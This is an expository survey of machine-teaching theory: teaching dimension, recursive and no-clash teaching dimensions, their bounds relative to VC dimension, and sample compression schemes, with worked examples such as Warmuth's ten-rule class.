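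In an infinite class, the process of striking out the easiest rules may never get started. Moran and colleagues give the example of the class of all rules "below q", where the limit q is a fraction and the instances are all fractions. Its VC dimension is 1, but no rule has a finite teaching set, since there are always further fractions between q and the nearest examples. If the learner prefers higher limits, however, a single example is enough. The teacher labels q itself negative, which leaves only the rules with limits up to q, and the learner picks the one with the highest limit.

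One example can single out one rule from infinitely many because the examples get longer, which a count of examples doesn't measure. On the natural numbers, a learner who prefers higher thresholds needs only one positive example for any threshold, the threshold itself. That example has 7 digits for "at least 1,000,000" and 101 digits for "at least 10^100".

Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri therefore measured the total *size* of the examples, which they call the teaching size. Their learner goes through the programs in a programming language from shortest to longest and picks the first one that fits the examples.

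If a learner considers every possible program, no finite set of examples is a teaching set for the rule "even numbers", because another program always agrees on all of them and differs later. But only finitely many programs are shorter than the shortest one for even numbers, so a learner that prefers short programs needs only enough examples to rule those out. Some programs run forever, and the learner cannot always tell which, but a limit on running time avoids this problem. In experiments with a simple programming language, Telle and colleagues found that the examples were usually smaller than the program they identified.

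### Classes whose RTD stays within the VC dimension

Like the teaching dimension, the RTD can be far below the VC dimension. Boxes in d dimensions, for example, have an RTD of 2 and a VC dimension of 2d. But nobody has found a class whose RTD exceeds its VC dimension by a large factor, and for several large families of classes the RTD never exceeds the VC dimension.

One such family is the *intersection-closed* classes, where the instances that any two rules both label positive are exactly the positive instances of some rule in the class. For example, two boxes overlap in a box, if an empty box counts as one. Any set of positive examples then has a single most specific rule that fits it. The teacher lists broader rules first and shows just enough positive instances to make the target the most specific rule that fits.

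The number of these examples cannot exceed the VC dimension. Suppose the teacher can't leave out any of them. Then for any selection of the examples, the most specific rule that contains the selection excludes the rest. If it contained another of the examples, x, then the examples other than x would already force x to be positive, and the teacher could have left x out. The class therefore shatters the whole set.

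The *maximum* classes are another family. A class with VC dimension d on n instances can have at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

rules, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n instances. This is known as Sauer's lemma, and a maximum class has exactly this many rules. With n = 100 and d = 1, the limit is 101, so the thresholds and the class of "nothing is positive" and the single-number rules are both maximum. Doliwa and colleagues prove that the RTD of a maximum class always equals its VC dimension.

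Samei and colleagues showed that the same limit on the number of rules holds with the RTD in place of d. A class with many rules on few instances therefore cannot have a very small RTD. On the 32 instances with five features, a class with an RTD of 1 can have at most 33 rules. The 243 conjunctions exceed this limit, which again shows that their RTD must be at least 2.

| Class | TD | RTD | VC dimension |
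|---|---|---|---|
| thresholds, 1 to 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "nothing is positive" and single numbers, 1 to 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| points and lines, p = 31 | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| monotone conjunctions of 5 features | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| conjunctions of 5 features | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| the same with the always-negative rule | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| boxes in 5 dimensions | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| all labellings of 32 instances | 32 | 32 | 32 |

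The points and lines are a useful test because even their *average* teaching set is large. Recursive teaching removes all the lines first, using two points for each. Each single point then needs only one example, the point itself, instead of 33 examples.

The RTD is also related to *self-directed* learning, in which the learner picks an instance, predicts its label, and is then told the correct label. Only wrong predictions count. For thresholds, the learner can go through 1, 2, 3, ... in order, always predicting "negative", and make at most one mistake. Doliwa and colleagues show that the RTD never exceeds the number of mistakes the best self-directed learner makes in the worst case.

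### Warmuth's class

The RTD can exceed the VC dimension, though. The smallest example is a class of ten rules on five instances that Manfred Warmuth found:

| Rule | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | − | − |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 4 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | + | − | − | − | + |
| 6 | − | + | − | + | + |
| 7 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 8 | + | + | − | + | − |
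| 9 | − | + | + | − | + |
| 10 | + | − | + | + | − |

The pattern is easier to see with the five instances in a circle, so that e is next to a. Rules 1 to 5 label two neighbours positive. Rules 6 to 10 label two neighbours and the instance opposite them positive. Turning the circle by one place turns each rule into another rule in the class, so checking a few cases is enough.

The VC dimension is less than 3 because the class cannot shatter any three instances. Three instances in a row, such as a, b and c, are never all positive. Any other three consist of two neighbours and the one opposite, such as a, b and d. These are never all negative, because no rule has all its positive instances among c and e.

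Two instances are either neighbours, like a and b, or have one instance between them, like a and c. These are the rules that fit each labelling:

| Labels | a and b | a and c |
|---|---|---|
| + + | 1, 8 | 7, 10 |
| + − | 5, 7, 10 | 1, 5, 8 |
| − + | 2, 6, 9 | 2, 3, 9 |
| − − | 3, 4 | 4, 6 |

All four labellings occur for each pair, so the VC dimension is 2. But each labelling fits at least two rules, so no rule has a teaching set of two examples. Three examples are enough for every rule. Rule 4 is the only one that labels a, b and c all negative, and rule 6 is the only one that labels them negative, positive and negative. Rotating the circle gives similar sets for the other rules. The first rule in any teaching plan therefore needs exactly three examples, and no later rule needs more, so the RTD is 3.

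Doliwa and colleagues prove that a class with fewer than ten rules or fewer than five instances can't do this. For the ten-rule bound, the main case is a class of VC dimension 2 in which no rule has a teaching set of two examples. If the rules disagree on an instance x, those that label it positive must shatter some pair of instances. Otherwise they would have a VC dimension of at most 1, so one further example would identify one of them, and that rule would have a teaching set of two.

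At least four rules therefore label x positive. Suppose there are exactly four. The rules that label x negative must miss one of the four labellings of the pair, because otherwise the class would shatter three instances. Only one rule in the whole class would then give the pair that labelling, so the pair would be a teaching set for that rule. So at least five rules label x positive. By the same argument, at least five label it negative.

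Combining k copies of the class, each on its own five instances, widens the gap between VC dimension and RTD. A rule in the combined class consists of one rule from each copy. Both measures add across copies, so the combined class has VC dimension 2k and RTD 3k. The difference grows without limit as k increases, but the ratio stays at 3/2.

Chen and colleagues used a computer search to find a class with a higher ratio of RTD to VC dimension. They wrote the conditions as a logical formula, with a yes/no variable for each possible rule, and gave it to a program that searches for solutions. To make the search manageable, they considered only classes that, like Warmuth's, stay the same when the instances are rotated. The class they found has 100 rules on 12 instances, a VC dimension of 3 and an RTD of 5. No known class has a ratio above 5/3.

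### One easy rule in every class

In *Open Problem*, Simon and Zilles (2015) asked whether the RTD is at most proportional to the VC dimension, meaning that there is a constant κ such that RTD(C) ≤ κ · d for every finite class C, where d is the VC dimension of C. Moran and colleagues interpret this as asking whether exact teaching is much harder than approximate learning.

The question looks as if it concerned all the rules in a class, but it comes down to the easiest one. Write TSmin(C) for the size of the smallest teaching set of any rule in C. Each step of the best teaching plan removes a rule that is easiest among those left, and the rules left are themselves a class. Doliwa and colleagues express this as

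RTD(C) = max of TSmin(C′) over all classes C′ contained in C

Removing rules never raises the VC dimension. So if every class with VC dimension d has at least one rule with a teaching set of, say, 3d examples, the teacher can keep removing such rules until none are left, and the RTD is at most 3d. Conversely, TSmin can't exceed the RTD, because the first rule removed needs at least TSmin examples. So if either quantity has an upper bound in terms of d that holds for every class, the same bound holds for the other.

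Any set of rules from C includes one that is fairly easy to teach. To find it, we repeatedly pick an instance on which the remaining rules disagree and give it the label that fewer of them assign. Each example eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so at most log₂ |C| examples are needed to leave a single rule. The RTD is therefore at most log₂ |C|, so it is at most 7 for the 243 conjunctions.

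This limit also makes it feasible to compute the RTD from a complete table of the class, because a program has to try only sets of up to log₂ |C| instances. For a table of size n, this takes time on the order of n^(log n), with a constant factor in the exponent. Manurangsi (2023), in *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension*, proved that no algorithm does substantially better if the exponential time hypothesis is true. That hypothesis states that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Given that refutation, Manurangsi's theorem no longer rules out a faster algorithm, although the refutation does not supply one.

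### Bounds in terms of the VC dimension

Kuhlmann showed in 1999 that every finite class with VC dimension 1 has a rule that needs only one example. Chen and colleagues summarize the proof, which starts with a labelled example that leaves the fewest rules, but at least one. Suppose it labels instance i positive and leaves two or more rules. Two of these rules disagree on some other instance j. The class doesn't shatter i and j, so all the rules that label i negative must give j the same label, say negative. Then the example "j is positive" leaves some, but not all, of the rules that fit the first example, and no others. This contradicts the choice of the first example, which must therefore leave exactly one rule.

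For higher VC dimensions, Moran and colleagues proved the first bound better than log |C|. It is proportional to d · 2^d · log log |C|, so it grows very slowly with the number of rules. Its constants are large, however, and for d = 2 it improves on log₂ |C| only once the class has more than 2^600 rules.

Chen and colleagues removed the number of rules from the bound by extending Kuhlmann's argument from one example to a batch of k = 2^d (d − 1) + 1 examples. They choose the k labelled examples that leave the fewest rules, but at least one, and claim that the surviving rules have a VC dimension of at most d − 1.

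Suppose instead that the survivors shatter a set Z of d instances. For each of the k instances in the batch, the rules that give it the opposite label must miss at least one labelling of Z, because otherwise the class would shatter d + 1 instances. There are only 2^d labellings of Z, so at least d instances in the batch share a missing labelling. Replace those d examples with the instances in Z, labelled in that way. Any rule that fits the new batch must also fit the d examples removed, so it was already among the survivors. But the survivors with other labellings of Z are gone, so the new batch leaves fewer rules than the old one, which is a contradiction.

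Repeating this lowers the VC dimension one step at a time. For d = 2, five examples reduce the VC dimension to 1, and a sixth leaves only one rule. In general, the RTD is at most 2^(d+1) · (d − 2) + d + 4.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, take smaller steps. They track how many labellings the class can produce on any x instances, rather than its VC dimension. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d produces at most (ex/d)^d labellings, which is no more than 1.72^x once x is about 4.7d. Each batch of examples then reduces x by one, leaving rules that produce at most 1.72^(x−1) labellings on any x − 1 instances. When x reaches 1, each instance has only one possible label, so a single rule is left. The size of each batch is proportional to x rather than exponential in d, and there are about 4.7d batches, so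 the total number of examples is proportional to d². The exact bound is 39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

The next table compares the two bounds with the highest RTD that results from combining copies of the classes described above:

| VC dimension | Highest RTD from these classes | Bound by Chen and colleagues | Bound by Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 150 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 | 343 |
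| 7 | 11 | 1,291 | 1,903 |
| 8 | 13 | 3,084 | 2,490 |
| 10 | 16 | 16,398 | 3,901 |

The quadratic bound is better only from d = 8 onwards. Even for d = 2, nobody knows whether the worst case is 3, 4, 5 or 6.

To get a linear bound with this method, each step would have to use a constant number of examples instead of a number proportional to x. Hu and colleagues see this as the bottleneck. Compton and colleagues found a more general obstacle. They analyse the greedy algorithm that always leaves as few rules as possible, and all the general bounds since Kuhlmann rely on it. The proofs differ mainly in the batch size, which is one example for Kuhlmann, two for Moran and colleagues, exponential in d for Chen and colleagues, and, with a slight modification, a multiple of d for Hu and colleagues.

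Their counterexample for batches of one consists of rectangles in the plane, arranged in levels. Each level has more than twice as many rectangles as all lower levels combined. All the rectangles on a level contain its centre point, while each point on a lower level is in exactly half of them. The example that leaves the fewest rules is therefore the centre of the highest level, labelled negative. It eliminates only that level, so the algorithm goes through the levels one by one.

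A more elaborate construction covers every batch size from two up to a small multiple of d. With any of these sizes, the algorithm needs a number of examples that grows with log log |C|, so no analysis of such small batches can give a bound that depends on d alone. This is not evidence against a linear bound, because the classes in both constructions contain rules with small teaching sets that the algorithm fails to find. If a linear bound holds, a batch whose size is a large enough multiple of d would identify a rule in a single step.

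### Whether a linear bound holds

The question was still open in November 2026. In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite the quadratic bound as the known result. Their theorem, which an AI system found, concerns compressing a given sample. It does not improve the bound on the RTD, where the teacher can choose examples from all instances.

The limited evidence favours a linear bound. Hu and colleagues show that if the rules are drawn at random, the RTD is almost always smaller than the VC dimension. They also point out that a counterexample would need a series of ever larger classes in which the ratio of RTD to VC dimension keeps growing, and that combining copies of known classes does not raise this ratio. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) gives a linear bound, 2d + 2, for another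 family. Its rules split the nodes of a network into two parts, so that any path without shortcuts between two nodes of the same part stays inside that part. Still, counterexamples are least likely to be found among random or well-structured classes.

A recent paper, *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, would settle the matter if its proof were correct, but the proof relies on a false lemma. The paper is about a different teaching model, but its argument would also imply that the RTD never exceeds d. According to the lemma, every finite class with VC dimension d has some set of d labelled examples that fits exactly one rule. Warmuth's class is a counterexample because it has VC dimension 2 and any two labelled examples from it fit at least two rules.

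## Collusion, no-clash teaching and sample compression

Recursive teaching already lets the learner assume a lot about how the teacher picks examples. If the two could agree on anything beforehand, teaching would be trivial. There are 243 conjunctions of five features and 496 pairs of instances, so the teacher and learner can number both and match each conjunction to the pair with the same number. To teach rule 17, the teacher shows pair 17, and the learner looks up the pair's number and ignores the labels. This works for any 243 rules, however they label the instances.

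A code that also uses the labels can use nine examples to convey any of the 4.3 billion labellings of the 32 instances. There are about 14.4 billion ways to choose nine instances and label them, and Hall's theorem, a result about matchings, guarantees that each labelling can be assigned its own set of nine examples that agree with it. The learner can then work out the other 23 labels, although nothing in the class connects them with the nine it was shown.

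In 1996, Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed the usual criterion for excluding such codes, which Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) restate in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*. For each rule c, the teacher gives a set of examples T(c), all labelled correctly for c. The learner must answer c when it receives T(c), and also when it receives T(c) with any further examples labelled correctly for c.

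Two codes for the thresholds show what the criterion excludes. In the first, the number i stands for "at least 101 − i", so the teacher conveys "at least 60" by showing that 41 is negative. If the learner also hears that 40 is negative, it has the message for "at least 61" as well. Both labels are true under both rules, so the learner cannot tell which rule is the target, and the code fails.

Now suppose that i stands for "at least i", and the teacher shows that 60 is positive. If the learner also hears that 61 is positive, it can still answer "at least 60", because "at least 61" labels 60 negative. This code passes, even though a learner that assumed nothing about the teacher would still have 60 thresholds to choose from.

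### No-clash teaching

Two rules *clash* if each of them fits the examples that the teacher would give for the other. In *no-clash teaching*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, the teacher may assign examples to rules in any way that avoids clashes. The *no-clash teaching dimension* (NCTD) is the size of the largest set in the best such assignment:

NCTD(C) = min over all no-clash assignments T of max over c in C of |T(c)|

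The original teaching dimension requires each rule's examples to exclude every other rule. No-clash teaching requires only that, for any two rules, the examples for at least one of them exclude the other. A teaching plan also meets this condition, but in a plan the earlier rule's examples must always exclude the later rule.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues give a small class where dropping the order helps. Four instances a, b, c and d lie in a circle, and each rule labels two neighbours positive:

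| Positive instances of the rule | Teacher's example | Other rule that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a is positive | d and a |
| b and c | b is positive | a and b |
| c and d | c is positive | b and c |
| d and a | d is positive | c and d |

Every example fits two rules, so no rule has a teaching set of one example, and both the teaching dimension and the RTD are 2. But no two rules clash, so the NCTD is 1. If the learner is told that a is positive, it can dismiss the rule "d and a", because the teacher would have shown d for that rule. The learner prefers each rule in the table to the one above it, and the first to the last. Preference-based teaching forbids such cycles.

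#### Why no other model needs fewer examples

Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that an assignment avoids clashes exactly when some learner can use it and meet the Goldman–Mathias criterion.

Suppose the assignment has no clashes. The learner looks for a rule c that fits every example it has received and whose own examples T(c) are all among them. There can't be two such rules, because each would fit the other's examples. So once the learner has received T(c), further true examples cannot change its answer.

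Conversely, suppose that two rules clash and the learner receives both rules' examples together. Every example is true of both rules, so the criterion requires the learner to answer with both rules at once, which is impossible. Any teaching model that meets the criterion is therefore a no-clash assignment and needs at least as many examples as the NCTD.

#### How much the learner saves

A class with an NCTD of 1 over n instances can have at most 2n rules. Each rule needs its own labelled example, because two rules with the same example would clash, and n instances provide only 2n labelled examples. The 243 conjunctions exceed the limit of 64 for their 32 instances, so their NCTD is at least 2. It is exactly 2 because the NCTD never exceeds the RTD, which is 2 for this class.

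*Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) describes all the classes that reach this limit. One such class contains the thresholds "at least 1" to "at least 100" and their opposites, "below 1" to "below 100". The teacher shows 60 as positive for "at least 60" and as negative for "below 60".

The other classes that reach the limit come from tournaments in which every two players meet once and no match is drawn. The players are the instances. Each player's rule labels that player and everyone they beat as positive, and the class also contains the opposite of each rule. To teach Ann's rule, the teacher shows that Ann is positive. If Bob beat Ann, this example also fits his rule, but his example, "Bob is positive", does not fit hers, so the two rules do not clash.

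Tournaments usually contain cycles, in which Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Carol and Carol beats Ann. A teaching plan cannot put the players' rules in a cycle in a helpful order. Simon proves that if the match results are random, the players' rules usually have an RTD of nearly log₂ n, although their NCTD is 1. The RTD of n rules cannot exceed log₂ n, so the gap is almost as large as possible. The VC dimension of these classes is also nearly log₂ n, so they don't show that the RTD can be much larger than the VC dimension.

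### Whether the criterion excludes cheating

Kirkpatrick and colleagues concede that nobody has a general definition of collusion. The class of all labellings of 32 instances suggests that the Goldman–Mathias criterion allows some collusion.

The teacher and learner can divide the 32 instances into 16 pairs. For each pair, the teacher shows the first instance if the two labels are the same and the second if they differ. If the learner sees the first instance labelled positive, it concludes that the second is positive too. If it sees the second labelled positive, it concludes that the first is negative. The teacher thus conveys 32 unrelated labels with 16 examples, because the choice of instance in each pair tells the learner the missing label. This is plainly a code, but it meets the criterion because the missing labels would only confirm the learner's answer if they arrived later.

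No assignment that meets the criterion can do better for this class. If two labellings differ on a single instance, the teacher must show that instance for at least one of them to avoid a clash. Each labelling differs from 32 others in this way, and each example separates it from only one of them, so the teacher needs at least 16 examples per labelling on average. The criterion excludes codes that fail when the learner sees more correctly labelled examples, but it still allows other codes, which need 16 examples instead of nine.

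The criterion also places few constraints on a learner whose examples come from someone other than the agreed teacher. If a sample does not contain the teacher's complete set of examples for any rule, the learner in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' proof may give any answer, even one that contradicts the sample.

The criterion also doesn't specify how teacher and learner come to share an assignment. In recursive teaching, both can work it out by removing the easiest rules. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that an algorithm can check in linear time whether a class has an RTD of 1, but that checking whether it has an NCTD of 1 is NP-hard.

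| Class | TD | RTD | NCTD | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thresholds, 1 to 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "at least 1" to "at least 100" and their opposites | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| conjunctions of 5 features | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Warmuth's class | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| all labellings of 32 instances | 32 | 32 | 16 | 32 |

### Whether the NCTD can exceed the VC dimension

In every row of this table, the NCTD is at most the VC dimension. Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no class where it is larger, and asked whether one exists. The best general bound comes from the RTD, which is never smaller than the NCTD and grows at most in proportion to the square of the VC dimension.

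Warmuth's class is an obvious place to look for a counterexample, because its RTD is larger than its VC dimension. It also breaks the proof in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, since each of its 40 labelled pairs fits two or three rules and the proof needs a pair that fits exactly one. Warmuth's class does not shatter any three instances, although the proof's faulty lemma assumes that any class without such a pair must do so.

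The theorem itself survives this test, because Warmuth's class has a no-clash assignment with two examples per rule. For each rule with only two positive instances, the teacher shows those two. The other five rules have three positive instances each, and the teacher shows two of them:

| Rule | Positive instances | The two that the teacher shows | Other rule that fits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | a, b, d | a, d | 10 |
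| 10 | a, c, d | a, c | 7 |
| 7 | a, c, e | c, e | 9 |
| 9 | b, c, e | b, e | 6 |
| 6 | b, d, e | b, d | 8 |

The last column leads from each rule to the next and back to rule 8. This is a cycle, which no teaching plan can contain. The class has exactly two rules per instance, so by Simon's theorem its NCTD could be 1 only if it contained the opposite of each of its rules. It doesn't, so one example per rule is not enough.

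#### Neighbourhoods in graphs

In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) still described the general question as open in October 2026, but they answered it for one family of rules, defined on planar graphs. A graph consists of points, some of which are joined by lines, and it is planar if it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The instances are the points, and each point has a rule that labels as positive its *closed neighbourhood*, which is the point itself and every point joined to it.

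Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) showed in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* that five examples are enough for these rules, or seven if all must be positive. Khazaliya and Kuske then reduced these numbers to two and four, and gave graphs that need that many.

The proof for two examples handles the graph one group of rules at a time. Every planar graph has a point u with at most five neighbours. Suppose first that u has at most four. The rules of u and its neighbours all label u positive, and every other rule labels u negative, so showing u separates this group from the rest. The group has at most five rules, and Khazaliya and Kuske prove that one more example per rule is always enough to avoid clashes among five rules. They then remove the group and repeat this on what is left. If every point has at least five neighbours, they find a suitable group of six rules instead.

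A proof for arbitrary graphs, not just planar ones, would settle the whole question, because, as Bhore and colleagues point out, a suitable graph can represent any finite class as a set of closed neighbourhoods. To build this graph, one adds a point for each rule, joins it to the rule's positive instances, and joins all the new points to one another.

Finding the exact NCTD is hard even in planar graphs. Khazaliya and Kuske show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given selection of closed neighbourhoods has an NCTD of at most 1. Bhore and colleagues had also derived limits on how fast any algorithm for general graphs could be, but those limits assume the exponential time hypothesis, which the NP-completeness result does not require.

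### Keeping part of a sample

A teacher may choose from all instances, but often someone has only a sample and wants to know how much of it to keep. A *sample compression scheme*, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986, consists of a compressor and a reconstructor. The compressor receives any sample that some rule in the class fits and keeps at most k of its examples, where k does not depend on the sample's size. It may also add a short string of bits. From this output alone, the reconstructor must produce a labelling that agrees with *every* example in the original sample.

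For thresholds, one example is enough. If the sample consists of 5, 15, …, 95, labelled by "at least 60", the compressor keeps only 65, the smallest number labelled positive. The reconstructor outputs "at least 65", which labels all ten numbers correctly. This rule mislabels the numbers from 60 to 64, but a compression scheme only has to label the sample correctly.

Compression therefore requires less than teaching, since the reconstructor need not find the target, but the compressor can only choose examples from the sample it is given. In recursive teaching, two opposite corners identify a rectangle in the plane. A sample might not contain any corners, so in Floyd and Warmuth's example the compressor keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points. The smallest rectangle around these four contains all the sample's positive points and none of its negative ones.

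Restricting a teaching plan to the instances in the sample doesn't directly give a compression scheme, because the plan then depends on which instances those are, and the reconstructor isn't given the full sample. Mansouri and Zilles (2022), in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*, announced a scheme based on recursive teaching, but withdrew the paper four days later because the construction contained an error.

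In the other direction, some compression schemes do provide no-clash assignments. A scheme is *stable* if deleting examples that the compressor did not keep never changes what it keeps. On a finite set of instances, the teacher can show the examples that a stable scheme would keep from the complete list of instances with the target's labels. If two rules clashed, their examples together would form a sample that could be obtained from either rule's complete list by deleting only examples the compressor did not keep. The compressor would then send the same message for both rules, and the reconstructor could not recover both. So a stable scheme needs at least as many examples as the NCTD.

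### Why compression implies generalization

Suppose a scheme keeps k of m random examples. For any fixed choice of k positions, the reconstructed rule depends only on the examples in those positions, so the other m − k examples are a fresh test of it. If the rule's true error is above ε, it labels all of those m − k examples correctly with probability below e^(−ε(m−k)).

The compressor chooses the positions after seeing the labels, so the argument has to cover every choice it could make. If N is the number of messages it could send, counting both the choice of positions and the extra bits, the probability that any of them leads to a bad rule that fits the whole sample is at most

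N · e^(−ε(m−k))

For thresholds, k is 1 and there are no extra bits. The compressor can keep any one of the m examples or none, so N = m + 1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 75 random examples, about the same as the 77 from the PAC formula for 101 rules. But N counts messages, not rules, so the figure stays 75 even for the infinitely many thresholds on a continuous line.

Compression with a fixed k thus guarantees PAC learning. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse holds, that is, whether every class with a finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that size proportional to d is enough. The first scheme that worked for every such class without growing with the sample came thirty years after the original question, and its size was exponential in d.

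Maximum classes, which have as many rules as their VC dimension d allows, have compression schemes that keep d examples. To extend this result, Floyd and Warmuth suggested adding rules to any given class until it becomes a maximum class. According to Cai and colleagues, later work showed that this raises the VC dimension exponentially for some classes, so the approach does not work in general.

### A near-quadratic scheme for every class

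In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits, where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The proof came from Cogentic, a system of cooperating AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The researchers asked it to settle the conjecture or improve the known bound, without hinting at how. Its first scheme had a size of roughly d^16, and it reduced this in stages to the published bound. This cost about $344 in total. The researchers then simplified the proof.

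The reconstructor takes a weighted vote among a limited number of rules instead of searching for a single good one. For every instance in the sample, more than half of the weight must be on the correct label. The message has to specify which rules vote and how much weight each one has.

#### Choosing the voters

The compressor and reconstructor fix an arbitrary order of all the rules in the class before they see any sample. The compressor then keeps a set W of instances from the sample. Rules that label W the same way form a *cell*, and the first rule in each cell gets a vote. The reconstructor can work out which rules vote from W without knowing its correct labels. By Sauer's lemma, at most (|W| + 1)^d rules vote.

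With the thresholds in increasing order and the sample 5, 15, …, 95 again, if W is empty, the only voter is "at least 1", which mislabels six of the ten numbers. If W contains only 55, the thresholds up to 55 form one cell and those from 56 up form the other. The voters are then "at least 1" and "at least 56", and the second fits the whole sample.

#### Setting the weights

If some weighting of the voters puts at most a quarter of the weight on the wrong label at every sample instance, the compressor can convey good weights with only O(d log d) labelled examples. It starts with equal weights. In each of a fixed number of rounds, it finds the sample instance where the weighted vote is worst, records that example, and reduces the weight of every voter that got it wrong. The average of the weights over all the rounds gives the correct label a majority at every sample instance. The reconstructor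 repeats the calculation from the recorded examples, using the extra bits to put them in order.

#### Finding W

Choosing W so that a good weighting exists is hard because only the first rule in each cell votes, and rules that make many mistakes may come before the good ones. The compressor starts with W empty and puts all the weight on one rule that fits the sample. It then works in rounds of two steps.

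In the first step, the compressor keeps W fixed and moves weight towards earlier rules within each cell, letting the weight on the wrong label at any sample instance rise by at most a small amount δ. To choose the new weighting, it considers a game between two weightings in which one rule is drawn at random from the same cell under each, and the earlier rule wins. It picks a weighting that no other permitted weighting beats more than half the time. At that point, only mistakes on the sample prevent more weight from moving forward. Cai and colleagues deduce that some way of drawing sample instances at random often separates rules that are far apart in a cell's order, where the distance between two rules is the weight between them.

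In the second step, the weights stay fixed and the compressor adds instances to W:

- If cells with at least half of the total weight are each dominated by a single rule, an ε-net of sample instances separates each dominant rule from all the earlier rules in its cell. The dominant rules become voters and together hold more than a quarter of the weight, so the search ends.
- Otherwise, much of the weight is spread out within cells. About 2/δ random instances then split these cells and raise the *entropy*, which measures in bits how widely the weight is spread across cells, by more than 1/128.

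In the second case, the entropy grows by a fixed amount each round, but it cannot exceed d · log₂(|W| + 1), which grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The search therefore ends after O(d log d) rounds. Each round adds O(d log d) instances, and the final ε-net adds O(d² log² d), which gives the total in the theorem.

The compressor chooses δ so that at most 1/16 of the weight is on the wrong label at any sample instance. Discarding the rules without a vote leaves at least 1/4 of the weight, so the share on the wrong label can rise at most fourfold, to the 1/4 that the weighting procedure allows.

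#### What remains open

The theorem describes how the size grows with d, but its constants are very large. For d = 1, the proof allows W to contain more than two billion instances, while thresholds need only one example. Cai and colleagues also do not say how long the compressor would take.

Most of the kept examples are used only to select the voters, without their labels, and these examples make the bound quadratic. Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture of a linear bound is still open. Some classes need at least d examples, and nobody has found a class that needs more than d labelled examples.

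The vote can also produce a labelling that is not a rule in the class, just as the majority vote of three conjunctions need not be a conjunction. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) gives a scheme that always returns a rule from the class, but its size is again exponential in d.

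## What the guarantee assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails

The original teaching dimension needs no agreed plan between teacher and learner, so its guarantee is sturdier than those of the cooperative models. It still rests on four premises:

1. The target belongs to the learner's hypothesis class.
2. Every example carries the label that the target gives it.
3. The learner outputs a rule from its class that is consistent with all the examples.
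4. No other rule in that class is consistent with them.

If all four assumptions hold, the learner always outputs the target, not just with high probability. The teacher must make the fourth one true, which requires knowing the learner's hypothesis class. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) states the usual assumption that teacher and learner both know the instances, the possible labels and the hypothesis class. In practice any of the four can fail, sometimes without the learner noticing.

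### A learner who considers other rules

Goldman and Kearns's five examples for "not v1, and v2, and v5" leave 2^27 rules open to a learner who allows every labelling of the 32 instances. Five examples can also be far too few after a much smaller change to the class. Suppose the learner also considers rules that join two conjunctions with "or". For every negative instance, such as 10110, the class then contains the rule "the target, or exactly 10110", which differs from the target only on that instance. The teacher therefore has to show all 28 negative instances.

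The four positive instances are also necessary. The rule "(the target and not v3) or (the target and not v4)" differs from the target only on 01111, and for each of the other three there is a similar rule that differs only on that instance. Allowing one extra conjunction therefore raises the number of examples needed from 5 to 32, as many as a learner with no restrictions needs.

Goldman and Kearns found with monotone formulas that a teacher cannot limit the number of conjunctions, so the learner has to know that number in advance. They also describe Jackson and Tomkins's proposal that the teacher give the learner a small amount of "trusted information" besides the examples. In the case above, the statement "there is only one conjunction" would let the teacher leave out 27 examples.

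The learner has to trust such a statement, because no small set of examples can confirm it. Goldman and Kearns also don't formally define what a teacher may tell the learner this way, and the most useful thing to tell would be the name of the target. A learner who prefers rules with fewer conjunctions needs no such statement, but the teacher then has to rely on that preference.

The class may also be too small to contain the target, and sometimes the learner can notice a problem. For example, if it considers only monotone conjunctions, the positive example 01001 means that the rule can require no variables other than v2 and v5. Every such rule labels 11001 positive, but the teacher labels it negative. No rule in the class fits both examples, so the learner knows that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is the class or a label.

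Other cases give no such warning. Suppose the true rule is "from 60 to 75", but the learner considers only thresholds. The teacher correctly labels 59 as negative and 60 as positive. The learner concludes "at least 60", which is wrong for the 25 numbers from 76 to 100.

*Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) considers a teacher in this position, who can only aim for the best rule available to the learner. In the example, this is "at least 101", which labels every number negative and is wrong about 16 of them. The teacher can lead the learner to this rule with a single true example, 100 labelled negative. The best lesson for this learner contains none of the numbers that the true rule labels positive, and a teacher who didn't know the learner's class would have no reason to choose it.

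### A wrong label

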